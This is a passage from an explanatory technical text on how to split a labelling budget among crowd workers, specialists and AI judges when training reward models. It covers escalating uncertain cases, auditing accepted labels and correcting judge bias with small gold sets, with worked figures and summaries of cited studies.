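Suppose a crowd worker's label costs $1 and is right 70% of the time, while a specialist's costs $10 and is right 90% of the time. If all errors are random flips, the earlier calculation shows that one specialist label carries as much information as 4 crowd labels on an exact tie, 6.1 when 90% of people would prefer the same answer, and at most 9.3 on the clearest pairs. Crowd labels are therefore the better buy whenever a specialist label costs more than 9.3 times as much, as it does here. Specialist labels are the better buy if they cost less than 4 times as much. Between those ratios, the choice depends on how clear the pairs are.

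Information from independent labels adds up, so splitting the budget between graders gains nothing on pairs of the same kind. Apart from the money spent on gold labels to measure error rates, the whole budget should go to the grader that provides the most information per dollar. By this reasoning, that would never be a specialist, because an AI judge that is right 70% of the time at one cent a label provides 250 times as much information per dollar as a specialist does.

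Systematic error changes the answer. Suppose the developer wants to learn how many points an answer deserves for being long. Specialists make only random errors, but crowd workers overvalue length by half a point. This is a mild bias. After their random flips, they pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time instead of 50%. With C dollars spent on crowd workers and S dollars on specialists, the expected squared errors of the two estimates are roughly

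crowd workers: b² + 25/C

specialists: 62.5/S

where b = 0.5 is the bias, and the other terms are one divided by the information that the money buys on near-ties. More crowd labels reduce only 25/C. Even a million of them would leave an error of half a point, which 25 specialist labels can match for $250.

The best estimate combines both sources. A developer who knows the rough size of the bias but not its direction should weight each source by the inverse of its expected squared error. The next dollar spent on crowd workers then adds 25/(25 + b²C)² to the precision of the estimate, while the next dollar spent on specialists always adds 1/62.5. These gains are equal at C = $58, so the first $58 should go to crowd workers and the rest to specialists.

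| Budget | Typical error, all crowd | Typical error, all specialist | Typical error, best split | Spent on crowd in best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.87 | $50 |
| $150 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | $58 |
| $1,000 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $58 |

With a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the amount for crowd workers rises to $363. If an AI judge with the same accuracy and bias replaces them at one cent a label, the amount falls to $15, which still buys about 1,500 labels. These amounts are for learning a single number, and a reward model has to learn many, so real budgets are far larger. Cheap labels should still take all of a small budget and a smaller share as the budget grows.

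### The quantity–quality experiment

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found this pattern when they trained a language model on weak and accurate labels. They used yes-or-no versions of language tasks, including questions about science and everyday social situations. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the accurate ones from the datasets' own answers. They set notional prices of $1 for an accurate label and $0.10 for a weak one.

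The researchers trained the larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the weak labels until its score on held-out labels stopped improving, then did the same with a separate set of accurate labels. The held-out labels also counted towards the budget. At each budget, the researchers varied the split between weak and accurate labels.

Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best at $256 and $512, and buying only accurate labels worked best from $1,024 upwards. Mallen and Belrose call these regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. With $64, a developer can buy either 64 accurate labels, which are too few for a model to learn the task, or 640 weak ones, from which it can learn a rough version. With about a thousand accurate labels, the model learns the task well enough that weak labels add little. In the mixed regime, the developer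 can afford as many weak labels as are useful but not enough accurate ones.

The table gives the results for three of the tasks, with the shares of labels converted into shares of spending.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels, share of all labels | Weak labels, share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
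| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

At $1,025, the best mixture on these tasks still included some weak labels, but only 4% of the money went to them, so the result hardly differs from the five-task average. The accuracies are uncertain by one to three points.

Mixing weak and accurate labels was less useful when a 4-billion-parameter model supplied better weak labels, because those labels did well on their own. When weak labels cost half as much as accurate ones, buying only accurate labels was already best with a budget of $1,025. Adding two solved examples to the prompt for each question raised accuracy with a $65 budget from 70% to 75%, and it made little difference whether the examples' answers were correct.

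Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because GPT-4o mini's earlier training may have made MMLU especially easy for it. If the trend holds, current models would reach the quality-dominant regime on much smaller budgets, at least when they already know the answers and the labels only show them what the task is. It is less clear whether this applies to preferences a model can't already know, such as one company's policy on tone.

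The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models, because the tasks were classification problems with known answers and the models are now old. The price of a weak label also excluded the cost of the 8,000 correct answers that the researchers used to train the 0.5B model. At $1 each, these would have cost about twice the largest budget in the table. Excluding them is reasonable if the weak labels stand for labels from crowd workers, who need no such training, but not if the developer has to train the cheap judge.

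### Why the accurate labels come last

Later training partly overwrites earlier training, so the order of the labels can matter. The best mixture at $257 contained about 1,200 weak labels and 135 accurate ones. In a single pool, the accurate labels would have hardly any effect because the weak ones outnumber them about nine to one. In the earlier example, graders who flip 30% of labels made a true preference of 90% look like 66%. Adding accurate labels that show the full 90% would raise that figure only to 68%.

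If the accurate labels come last, the model starts the second stage at about 66% and every label then moves it towards 90%. The model keeps most of what it learned from the weak labels on questions that the accurate ones don't cover. If the order were reversed, the long stage of weak labels would move the model back towards 66%. A model can memorise the 135 labels in the last stage, so Mallen and Belrose stopped training when the held-out score stopped improving.

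The experiments did not include pooled or reversed training, so they don't show how much the order of training contributed. A developer who knows the graders' error rates could include them in the likelihood and train on all the labels at once, but finishing on accurate labels could still help against systematic errors.

### Later tests on preference data

The closest later test used preference labels and real prices, though it didn't repeat the two-stage training. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data at $1.30 a pair with AI-generated data at one or two cents a pair. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

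AI-generated data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data did little up to $1,000, which buys only 769 pairs. At $13,000, human data beat the best result from AI-generated data for two of the three models on helpfulness, but for none on summarization. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summarization fell from 41% before training to 20% after $300 of human data, and recovered to 42% only after $7,800.

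These results are consistent with the cheap source being better at low budgets and then reaching a ceiling. They don't show a range of budgets where mixing the two sources works best. Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data, and on average no mixture beat the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarization, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for AI-generated data alone.

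The experiment by Banerjee and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that developers should commit to one source. They mixed human and AI-generated data in a single training run. The AI-generated pairs were so cheap that, for helpfulness, they made up 57% to 87% of the mixture while using at most 5% of the budget. Spending a little on cheap labels may be sensible, but giving them most of the influence is not. Training on the human data last might have worked better. The two sources also had different prompts and answers, so the experiment compares whole datasets, not just graders.

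*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for mixing. Its cheap grader was a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, trained on 500 gold labels. DPO on the probe's labels did better than DPO on 1,000 gold labels, twice as many as the probe was trained on, but worse than DPO on 2,500. A developer with a few thousand gold labels would therefore not need the probe.

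### Buying true outcomes or preferences

For some tasks, an expensive investigation can establish the true answer, while a preference shows only which of two AI predictions is closer to it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a budget between the two so as to estimate a statistic, such as the relationship between hedging words and politeness, with as little variance as possible. The developer has two free AI predictions for every case. A preference costs 1, and the true answer costs ρ and also reveals the preference.

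Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, uses a first batch of fully labelled cases to predict the variance under each possible allocation. It then picks the allocation with the lowest variance that the budget allows. In the simplest version, which treats all cases alike, it is worth buying some preferences when

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the shares of the relevant variation that the developer can account for with the true outcome, with a preference, and with the free predictions alone. If these are 100%, 60% and 50%, the threshold is 0.5/0.1, or 5. When an outcome costs 10 times as much as a preference, the best plan is to buy outcomes for two thirds of the cases that get any label and only preferences for the rest. This lowers the variance due to missing labels by just 2% compared with buying outcomes alone. When an outcome costs 100 times as much, the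 reduction is about 13%, and it cannot exceed 20% however cheap preferences become.

Dong and colleagues also prove that preferences can't entirely replace outcomes. Unless a preference contains everything relevant in the outcome, the variance grows without limit as the share of outcomes approaches zero.

The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores. It gave narrower confidence intervals than buying outcomes alone, and these still contained the reference value about as often as they should. However, the preferences were computed from the human scores, so they were all correct. Preferences from fallible graders would be worth less. The method also estimates a statistic and does not train a reward model, so the threshold can guide reasoning about reward models but does not apply to them directly.

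### Overall scores or separate criteria

A cheap label can also be one that makes fewer distinctions. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, compare detailed labels, which score an answer on K criteria such as factuality and style, with coarse labels, which give one overall score. The overall score is a weighted average of the criteria, and the developer wants to predict all K of them. In a linear model with random noise, the decision depends on

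λ = (price ratio) × (noise ratio) × (sum of the squared weights)

where both ratios divide the figure for a detailed label by the figure for a coarse one, and noise means variance. If the developer knows the weights, coarse labels are worth buying only when λ exceeds K.

Suppose there are five equally weighted criteria and both kinds of label are equally noisy. The sum of the squared weights is 1/5, so coarse labels are worth buying only if a detailed label costs more than 25 times as much as a coarse one. At a price ratio of 100, λ is 20. The best split then puts 5.6% of the budget into coarse labels, which buys about six for every detailed one and reduces the expected squared error by 5.6%. The reduction is always less than 1/K, here 20%, because an overall score gives no information about how the criteria differ from one another.

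If the developer doesn't know the weights, the threshold rises to dK/(d − K + 1), where d is the number of input features. With five criteria (K = 5), the threshold is 15 for 6 features and 6.25 for 20, and it falls back almost to 5 for thousands. Xu and colleagues designed a procedure that learns the weights while it buys labels. In simulations with 20 features and λ at 20 times the threshold, the procedure reduced cumulative error by 5.3% compared with buying only detailed labels. With λ at five times the threshold, the reduction was 1.1% and could have been due to chance.

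This result matters for reward models that score each criterion separately. If the developer wants only an overall preference, an overall label measures the target directly and the limit of 1/K doesn't apply.

### Cheap judges that improve

An AI judge can become more accurate with calibration, so spending on it may also make its later labels more valuable. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a developer trying to find the best of several options. Each query goes either to a cheap judge, whose bias shrinks the more it evaluates an option, or to an expensive, unbiased verifier.

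The rule queries the cheap judge until the random error in the judge's average falls below a set threshold. An ordinary rule would then switch to the verifier, but this one first checks whether a few more cheap queries would lower the bound on the judge's bias by a worthwhile amount, and continues with the judge if so. The extra queries on any option can't cost more in total than one verifier query.

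In a test with four ways of prompting a model, the verifier cost 500 times as much as the judge. The judge's bias shrank by a fixed formula but never disappeared. Regret, the cost-weighted loss from trying worse options, averaged 4,023 under this allocation rule, 5,201 without the extra cheap queries and 5,083 with the verifier alone. The true advantage over the verifier alone may be smaller than this difference of 1,060, because a separate paired comparison estimated it at 619, with a 95% interval from 12 to 1,227.

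Lu and colleagues also trained a real judge to recognise correct answers. Its accuracy was 49% after 32 training examples, 57% after 512, 70% after 2,048 and 76% after 8,192. In the same kind of test with versions of this judge, their rule beat the verifier alone, but using only the improving judge did better still.

The model leaves out an important cost, the gold labels needed to train the judge. Going from 512 to 8,192 training examples takes 7,680 more of them. If errors are random, this raises the information in each of the judge's labels on close calls from about 2% to 27% of that in a perfect label. The developer could instead train the reward model directly on the gold labels, so calibration is the better use of them only if the judge will go on to label more than about 30,000 pairs. Labelling that many pairs costs at most $300 at a cent or less per label, so calibration will often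 be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out any bias that remains after calibration.

### Active teacher selection

A developer who collects labels one at a time can revise the split after each answer. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose the next grader. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and takes each grader's sensitivity β as given. For each grader, it calculates how accurate the reward estimate would be, on average, after one more answer from that grader. It then picks the grader whose answer would improve the estimate most.

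A less sensitive grader is sometimes the better choice, because its occasional mistakes help show how large the gap between two answers is. In the earlier comparison of graders with β = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the more sensitive grader would be worth up to four times the other's price when the two answers are tied, but less than half the other's price when they are six points apart.

Freedman and colleagues also account for graders' prices and plan further ahead. At each step, their algorithm either acts on what it has learned, which earns a reward it can't observe, or pays a grader to compare two items. It simulates possible sequences of future steps and chooses the step with the highest expected total reward, minus payments to graders. It therefore stops asking when another answer would be unlikely to change its decision.

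In one test, the algorithm recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. It earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. That comparison favours the algorithm, because the simpler methods always asked a professor who preferred a paper type worth 8 points to one worth 1 only 52% of the time. The algorithm also earned more than a version of itself that chose the professor at random, which is a fairer comparison. In a simulated vaccine trial, the graders were a symptom survey costing $1.20 and laboratory tests costing $42 and $62, and the algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at random without testing earned slightly more during the trial but didn't reveal which vaccine was best.

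The method needs each grader's sensitivity, β, which Freedman and colleagues estimate by asking every grader about the same pair many times. β is proportional to the log odds that a grader picks the better answer, so a grader who picks it 90% of the time is 2.6 times as sensitive as one who picks it 70% of the time. In simulations with the highest value set to 1, the typical error was about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a guesser from an expert but too large to separate similar graders.

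The larger obstacle is that the algorithm tracks a probability for every combination of item values, which is feasible for three types of paper but not for a neural reward model. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, a 2026 method instead chooses the conversation and the grader together using D-optimality, a criterion that favours the labels that most reduce overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. They caution that such methods rely on approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

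## Sending only the uncertain cases to more accurate graders

Escalation is a simpler way to choose a grader for each case. A cheap grader labels every pair, and a better grader relabels only the pairs whose first label seems doubtful, judging by a signal such as the first grader's confidence. If an AI judge costs one cent a label and a specialist costs $10, escalating 15% of the pairs brings the average cost to $1.51 per pair.

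Escalation raises accuracy only if the second grader is more accurate than the first on the escalated cases. Compared with using the cheap grader alone,

gain = share of cases escalated × (second grader's accuracy on them − first grader's accuracy on them)

The second grader labels only the uncertain cases, so only their accuracy on those cases matters. Higher overall accuracy adds nothing if the grader also gets these cases wrong, and someone who is less accurate overall can still be the right choice.

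### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested escalation on fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict was the gold label. The cheap grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web for evidence before giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. A group of 475 crowd workers also checked the sentences without AI help, and each sentence received five or six judgements.

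The AI was right more often than the crowd workers' majority vote, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Sentences | AI | Human majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with the lowest AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

The escalated sentences were 14.6% of the total, and the humans were 10.8 points more accurate on them. Escalating them therefore raises overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct labels.

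Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of giving crowd workers AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Only one significantly raised individual workers' accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. That method showed them the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Workers who saw the full reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. In a larger follow-up that showed workers only this evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

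In a follow-up round, individual workers without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before. Sending the uncertain cases to unassisted workers now gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing workers the AI's evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing its verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate.

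The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, which makes the combination look better than it is. The combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 74%, so the gain probably isn't only due to that choice. The study measured label accuracy and did not train a reward model on the labels. How much 30 corrected labels would help a reward model depends on whether they fix scattered errors or a recurring one.

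### Finding the doubtful cases

An AI judge's stated confidence can be a very misleading guide to which cases need a more accurate grader. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when a description contained no information about the dice, and 0.4 when it said only that the dice were weighted. The predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases.

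Agreement between varied runs seems to work better than stated confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, prompted a judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. Confidence was low when the runs disagreed. For GPT-4 Turbo on chat answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.5 points, compared with 21.5 points for stated confidence.

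A judge may be uncertain because it can't identify the better answer, or because people disagree about which is better. Another label helps much less when people disagree. On the pairs that Jung and colleagues' judges declined to label, the majority answer received 82% of human votes on average, compared with 90% on the pairs they labelled. Escalated cases are therefore somewhat harder for humans too, and one specialist's verdict on them is a less reliable gold label.

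Lail estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately by treating the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels and adding the labels already collected. In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, the developer could send a tenth of the pairs for more human labels. Choosing the pairs where the judge's estimated ignorance was greatest removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing those with the greatest total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest human labels so far removed 14.3, so a developer could use that rule instead of the model.

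### Setting the threshold

A developer needs a separate set of labelled pairs to choose the threshold. Jung and colleagues use a few hundred human labels and start with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9% confidence. They count how often the judge disagrees with humans above that threshold, and calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements. They then lower the threshold step by step, repeating the test, and keep the last threshold before this upper bound exceeds the target.

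The margin for sampling error makes a large difference. With 500 calibration pairs and a target of 85% agreement with humans, choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate met the target in only 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using the upper bound, with cheaper judges trying each pair first, met it in 91%, but the judges labelled only 63% of the pairs. The guarantee applies only to the average over all accepted pairs, so the error rate on dose questions could still be far above 15%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to choices among more than two answers.

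The second grader can be another AI judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paired Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, with GPT-6 Astra. Jev costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12. On 4,850 benchmark items, a confidence threshold of 90% gave these results:

| Items | Jev | GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,744 that Jev kept | 94.7% | 94.4% |
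| 1,106 that Jev escalated | 67.7% | 75.0% |

The combination was right on 90.2% of items, slightly more than GPT-6 alone (90.0%), at a third of the price. Li and colleagues also set the threshold using 96 pairs and then tested it on 1,610 others, where the combination scored 93.4% and GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%.

The same procedure failed with a different second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The procedure chose a threshold of 70%, which lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on difficult questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from such questions. A rule with a margin for sampling error, applied to about 100 labels, cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, this rule matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. But it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter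 of the cost, so a safe threshold may leave few pairs for the cheap grader to label when the material is difficult.

### RLTHF

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used escalation to build training data for a reward model. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, uses the reward model itself to find the doubtful labels.

1. An AI model labels every pair, following a short description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
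2. The developer trains a first reward model on these labels.
3. For each training pair, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and ranks the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns the reward model has learned. A negative gap means that the reward model contradicts the label.
4. The method flips the most strongly contradicted labels without asking a human. It sets the cut-off by finding the point in the ranking above which gaps rise sharply and reversing the sign. If that point is at +2, it flips labels with gaps below −2.
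5. Humans label the next pairs in the ranking, starting from the cut-off.
6. The next training set contains each human-labelled pair four times, along with the AI-labelled pairs that have large positive gaps. It leaves out many of the AI labels in the middle of the ranking, especially in early rounds.
7. The developer trains a new reward model on this set, ranks all the pairs again and repeats the process.

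The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the rest. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after humans labelled 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. These pairs all came from the random quarter, so humans labelled nearly one in four of the pairs in it. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs by hand raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after humans labelled 7% of the dataset.

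Choosing the right pairs for humans to label was not enough on its own. The table shows accuracy after five rounds that started from labels by GPT-4o mini, a weaker model.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reward model, before any rounds | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels without steps to increase their influence | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

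The third version used each human label once and kept the doubtful AI labels. It gained about one point, which is surprisingly little given that humans had relabelled up to a fifth of the pairs in that quarter of the data by the fifth round. Xu and colleagues suggest that the remaining wrong labels outweighed the human ones and made it harder to find the next pairs worth checking. Leaving out doubtful AI labels probably mattered more than repeating human ones. In a separate test, using each human label only once slowed progress only in the early rounds.

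The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled by humans | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

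However, the "human" labels in this experiment were altered versions of the datasets' existing labels, not new annotations. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They then used the altered labels both as the simulated human's answers and as the ground truth for measuring accuracy. The flips probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced, since a model trained with DPO on the altered HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the originals.

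This set-up favours RLTHF. The simulated human never disagreed with the reference, whereas real graders would make mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that the method sends them. The reference also contained only labels that had passed a reward model's consistency check, which should make them easier for another reward model to learn. That first model was trained on every human label in the dataset, so the 6% contained information from the other 94%. The advantage over random selection is large enough that some of it would probably remain with real graders, but this evidence doesn't show that a developer could replace 94% of human labelling.

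Escalation can also happen later, during reinforcement learning. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model handles most comparisons between new answers, and a stronger AI judge handles those where the reward model is uncertain.

### Deferring to an oracle in robot learning

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri et al., 2026) uses a similar scheme to train simulated robot arms. The less accurate grader is a small vision-language model that scores how closely an image matches a description such as "open the door". To compare two recordings of the robot, it adds up the scores for the images in each recording and labels the recording with the higher total as better. The more accurate grader is an oracle, a human or a large AI model whose answers the method treats as correct.

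ROVED trains a reward model on labels from a small vision-language model, then uses the reward model to help check those labels. It keeps labels that roughly fit the reward model's predictions and flips those the reward model gives a probability below 0.1%. It sends some of the labels in between to the oracle, up to a fixed budget. Both models are then trained on the oracle's answers, so the vision-language model's labels improve over time.

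On eight tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons, ROVED needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels to match PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally. ROVED did worse when the researchers chose the oracle's cases at random, and success rates rose and then fell when they stopped updating the vision-language model. These results support sending uncertain cases to the oracle more directly than the fact-checking study does, because they measure how well the trained robot performs.

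### Confident mistakes

Escalation cannot correct the cheap grader's confident mistakes, because the better grader never sees them. In the fact-checking study, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences above the confidence threshold. Even perfect grading of the 280 sentences below the threshold would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Confidence is better at revealing random errors than systematic ones. A judge that has trouble with close calls will often have low confidence on the pairs it gets wrong, but one that favours long answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer. Li and colleagues found evidence of this on pairs that varied in writing style. Of Jev's confident verdicts, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% brought the combination level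 with GPT-6 on those harder pairs, but only by escalating 76% of them.

The kidney question is a pair of this kind. If the AI judge is 95% confident that the long answer is better, the pharmacist never sees the pair and can't choose the short one. Flipping labels automatically can make the problem worse. If the reward model has learned to favour longer answers, RLTHF may replace a correct dose label with a wrong one, and no human will check it.

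Even if a confident mistake is escalated, a second AI grader may not correct it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three other AI judges on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. But combining Jev with one of these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Escalating from one AI judge to another therefore mainly saves money.

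### Auditing a random sample

To find confident mistakes, the developer can also send the better grader a random sample of the labels that the escalation rule accepted. If a share e of the accepted labels is wrong, an audit of n labels has this chance of finding at least one error:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an audit of n labels finds no errors, the true error rate is unlikely to be much above 3/n. The exact 95% upper bound is the error rate e at which an audit has a 5% chance of finding no errors. The table assumes the auditor is always right and charges $10 a label.

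| Labels audited | Upper bound if the audit finds no errors | Chance of finding an error that affects 1% of accepted labels | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% | $500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | $3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | $10,000 |

An audit of 100 accepted sentences in the fact-checking study would have found seven or eight errors on average. If it had found eight, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would have been 14%. Even that imprecise estimate would have been enough to show that confident mistakes were a serious problem.

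Narrow mistakes are harder to find, because a single error in 300 labels looks like a random slip. The developer needs about 900 checks, which cost $9,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples of a mistake that affects 1% of accepted labels. Sampling a suspected problem directly is much cheaper. If dose questions make up 1% of accepted labels and the AI judge gets half of them wrong, 20 checks on dose questions will find about ten errors, while 20 random checks will probably find none. The developer can then escalate every dose question, whatever the judge's confidence. The developer still needs a random sample to find problems that nobody suspects.

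RLTHF includes a small check of this kind. Before the first round of corrections, humans review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those where the reward model agrees strongly with the AI's labels. For HH-RLHF, that is at most 161 pairs. This should reveal whether the AI judge has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects only dose questions.

As with check questions, the auditor's own errors make the measured error rate less accurate. Specialists who are right 90% of the time and err independently will disagree with 10% of the accepted labels if every label is correct, and with 14% if 5% are wrong. Telling these two cases apart reliably takes nearly 500 checks, so it helps to have a second specialist review the disagreements. An auditor who shares the cheap grader's mistakes is worse, because it will miss them. If 5% of accepted labels are wrong and an AI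 auditor repeats 96% of those mistakes but makes no others, it will report an error rate of 0.2%.

An audit also corrects a bias in estimates of the cheap grader's reliability. A developer who checked only the escalated sentences in the fact-checking study would have concluded that the AI was right 60.5% of the time, when its overall accuracy was 87.7%. Randomly checking the accepted labels lets the developer estimate the AI's accuracy on those cases too, then average the two rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

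## Using a small trusted set to correct and weight a large untrusted one

The gold labels that a developer buys to audit a cheap grader can also help correct the errors they reveal. Adding them to the training data often has little effect, because there are only a few hundred of them among hundreds of thousands of cheap labels. They have more influence if the developer uses them to decide how to correct or weight the cheap labels.

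Suppose a pharmacist has labelled 300 pairs of answers about doses for a developer. The developer can train several reward models on cheap labels and keep the one that agrees with the pharmacist most often, or put some of the pharmacist's pairs in an AI judge's prompt as worked examples. The developer can also train a small reward model on the 300 pairs and discard the cheap labels that this model contradicts. Another option is to adjust the weight of each cheap label until a model trained on the weighted labels predicts the pharmacist's choices.

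Choosing between models needs the fewest gold labels. With 100 gold pairs, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of four percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a bad model but not to rank two good ones. Gold pairs that were used as worked examples or to set weights can't fairly test the result, so the developer has to keep some pairs back.

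### Subtracting the judge's bias

Gold labels can correct cheap ones without showing which of them are wrong. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) take pairs that have both an AI label and a human label, measure how much the AI's errors change the training loss, and subtract that amount:

corrected loss = AI-label loss on all pairs − (AI-label loss on gold pairs − human-label loss on gold pairs)

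Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer on 70% of all pairs. On 200 gold pairs, the judge picks it 140 times and specialists pick it 100 times. The judge's bias is 20 points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected rate of 50%. Unlike corrections for a known flip rate, this correction also works for systematic errors, as long as the gold pairs resemble the rest.

However, the gold set limits the precision of the corrected figure. If the judge and the specialists disagree on 30% of the 200 pairs, its standard error is about 3.6 points. The specialists' labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the AI labels add nothing. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and the bias is five points, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. On close calls, the AI labels are useful only if the judge disagrees with the gold labels on less than about a quarter of pairs.

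Xia and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews by flipping 40% of the labels and restoring the right label for a fifth of the pairs. The average score for positive sentiment, out of 1, was 0.885 with ordinary DPO on the mixture, 0.975 with the correction and 0.988 when every label was right. However, the flips were random, so the experiment didn't test the correction on the systematic errors it is meant for. With 40% disagreement, training on the restored labels alone might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

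### Gold, silver and unverified pools

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers at Skywork AI sorted 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources into tiers, based on how carefully each label had been checked. Human annotators checked the gold pairs, AI judges guided by gold examples labelled the silver pairs, and the unverified pairs kept their original labels.

The gold set was a tiny part of the collection. According to the paper, humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, which is about one label for every 400 pairs in the collection.

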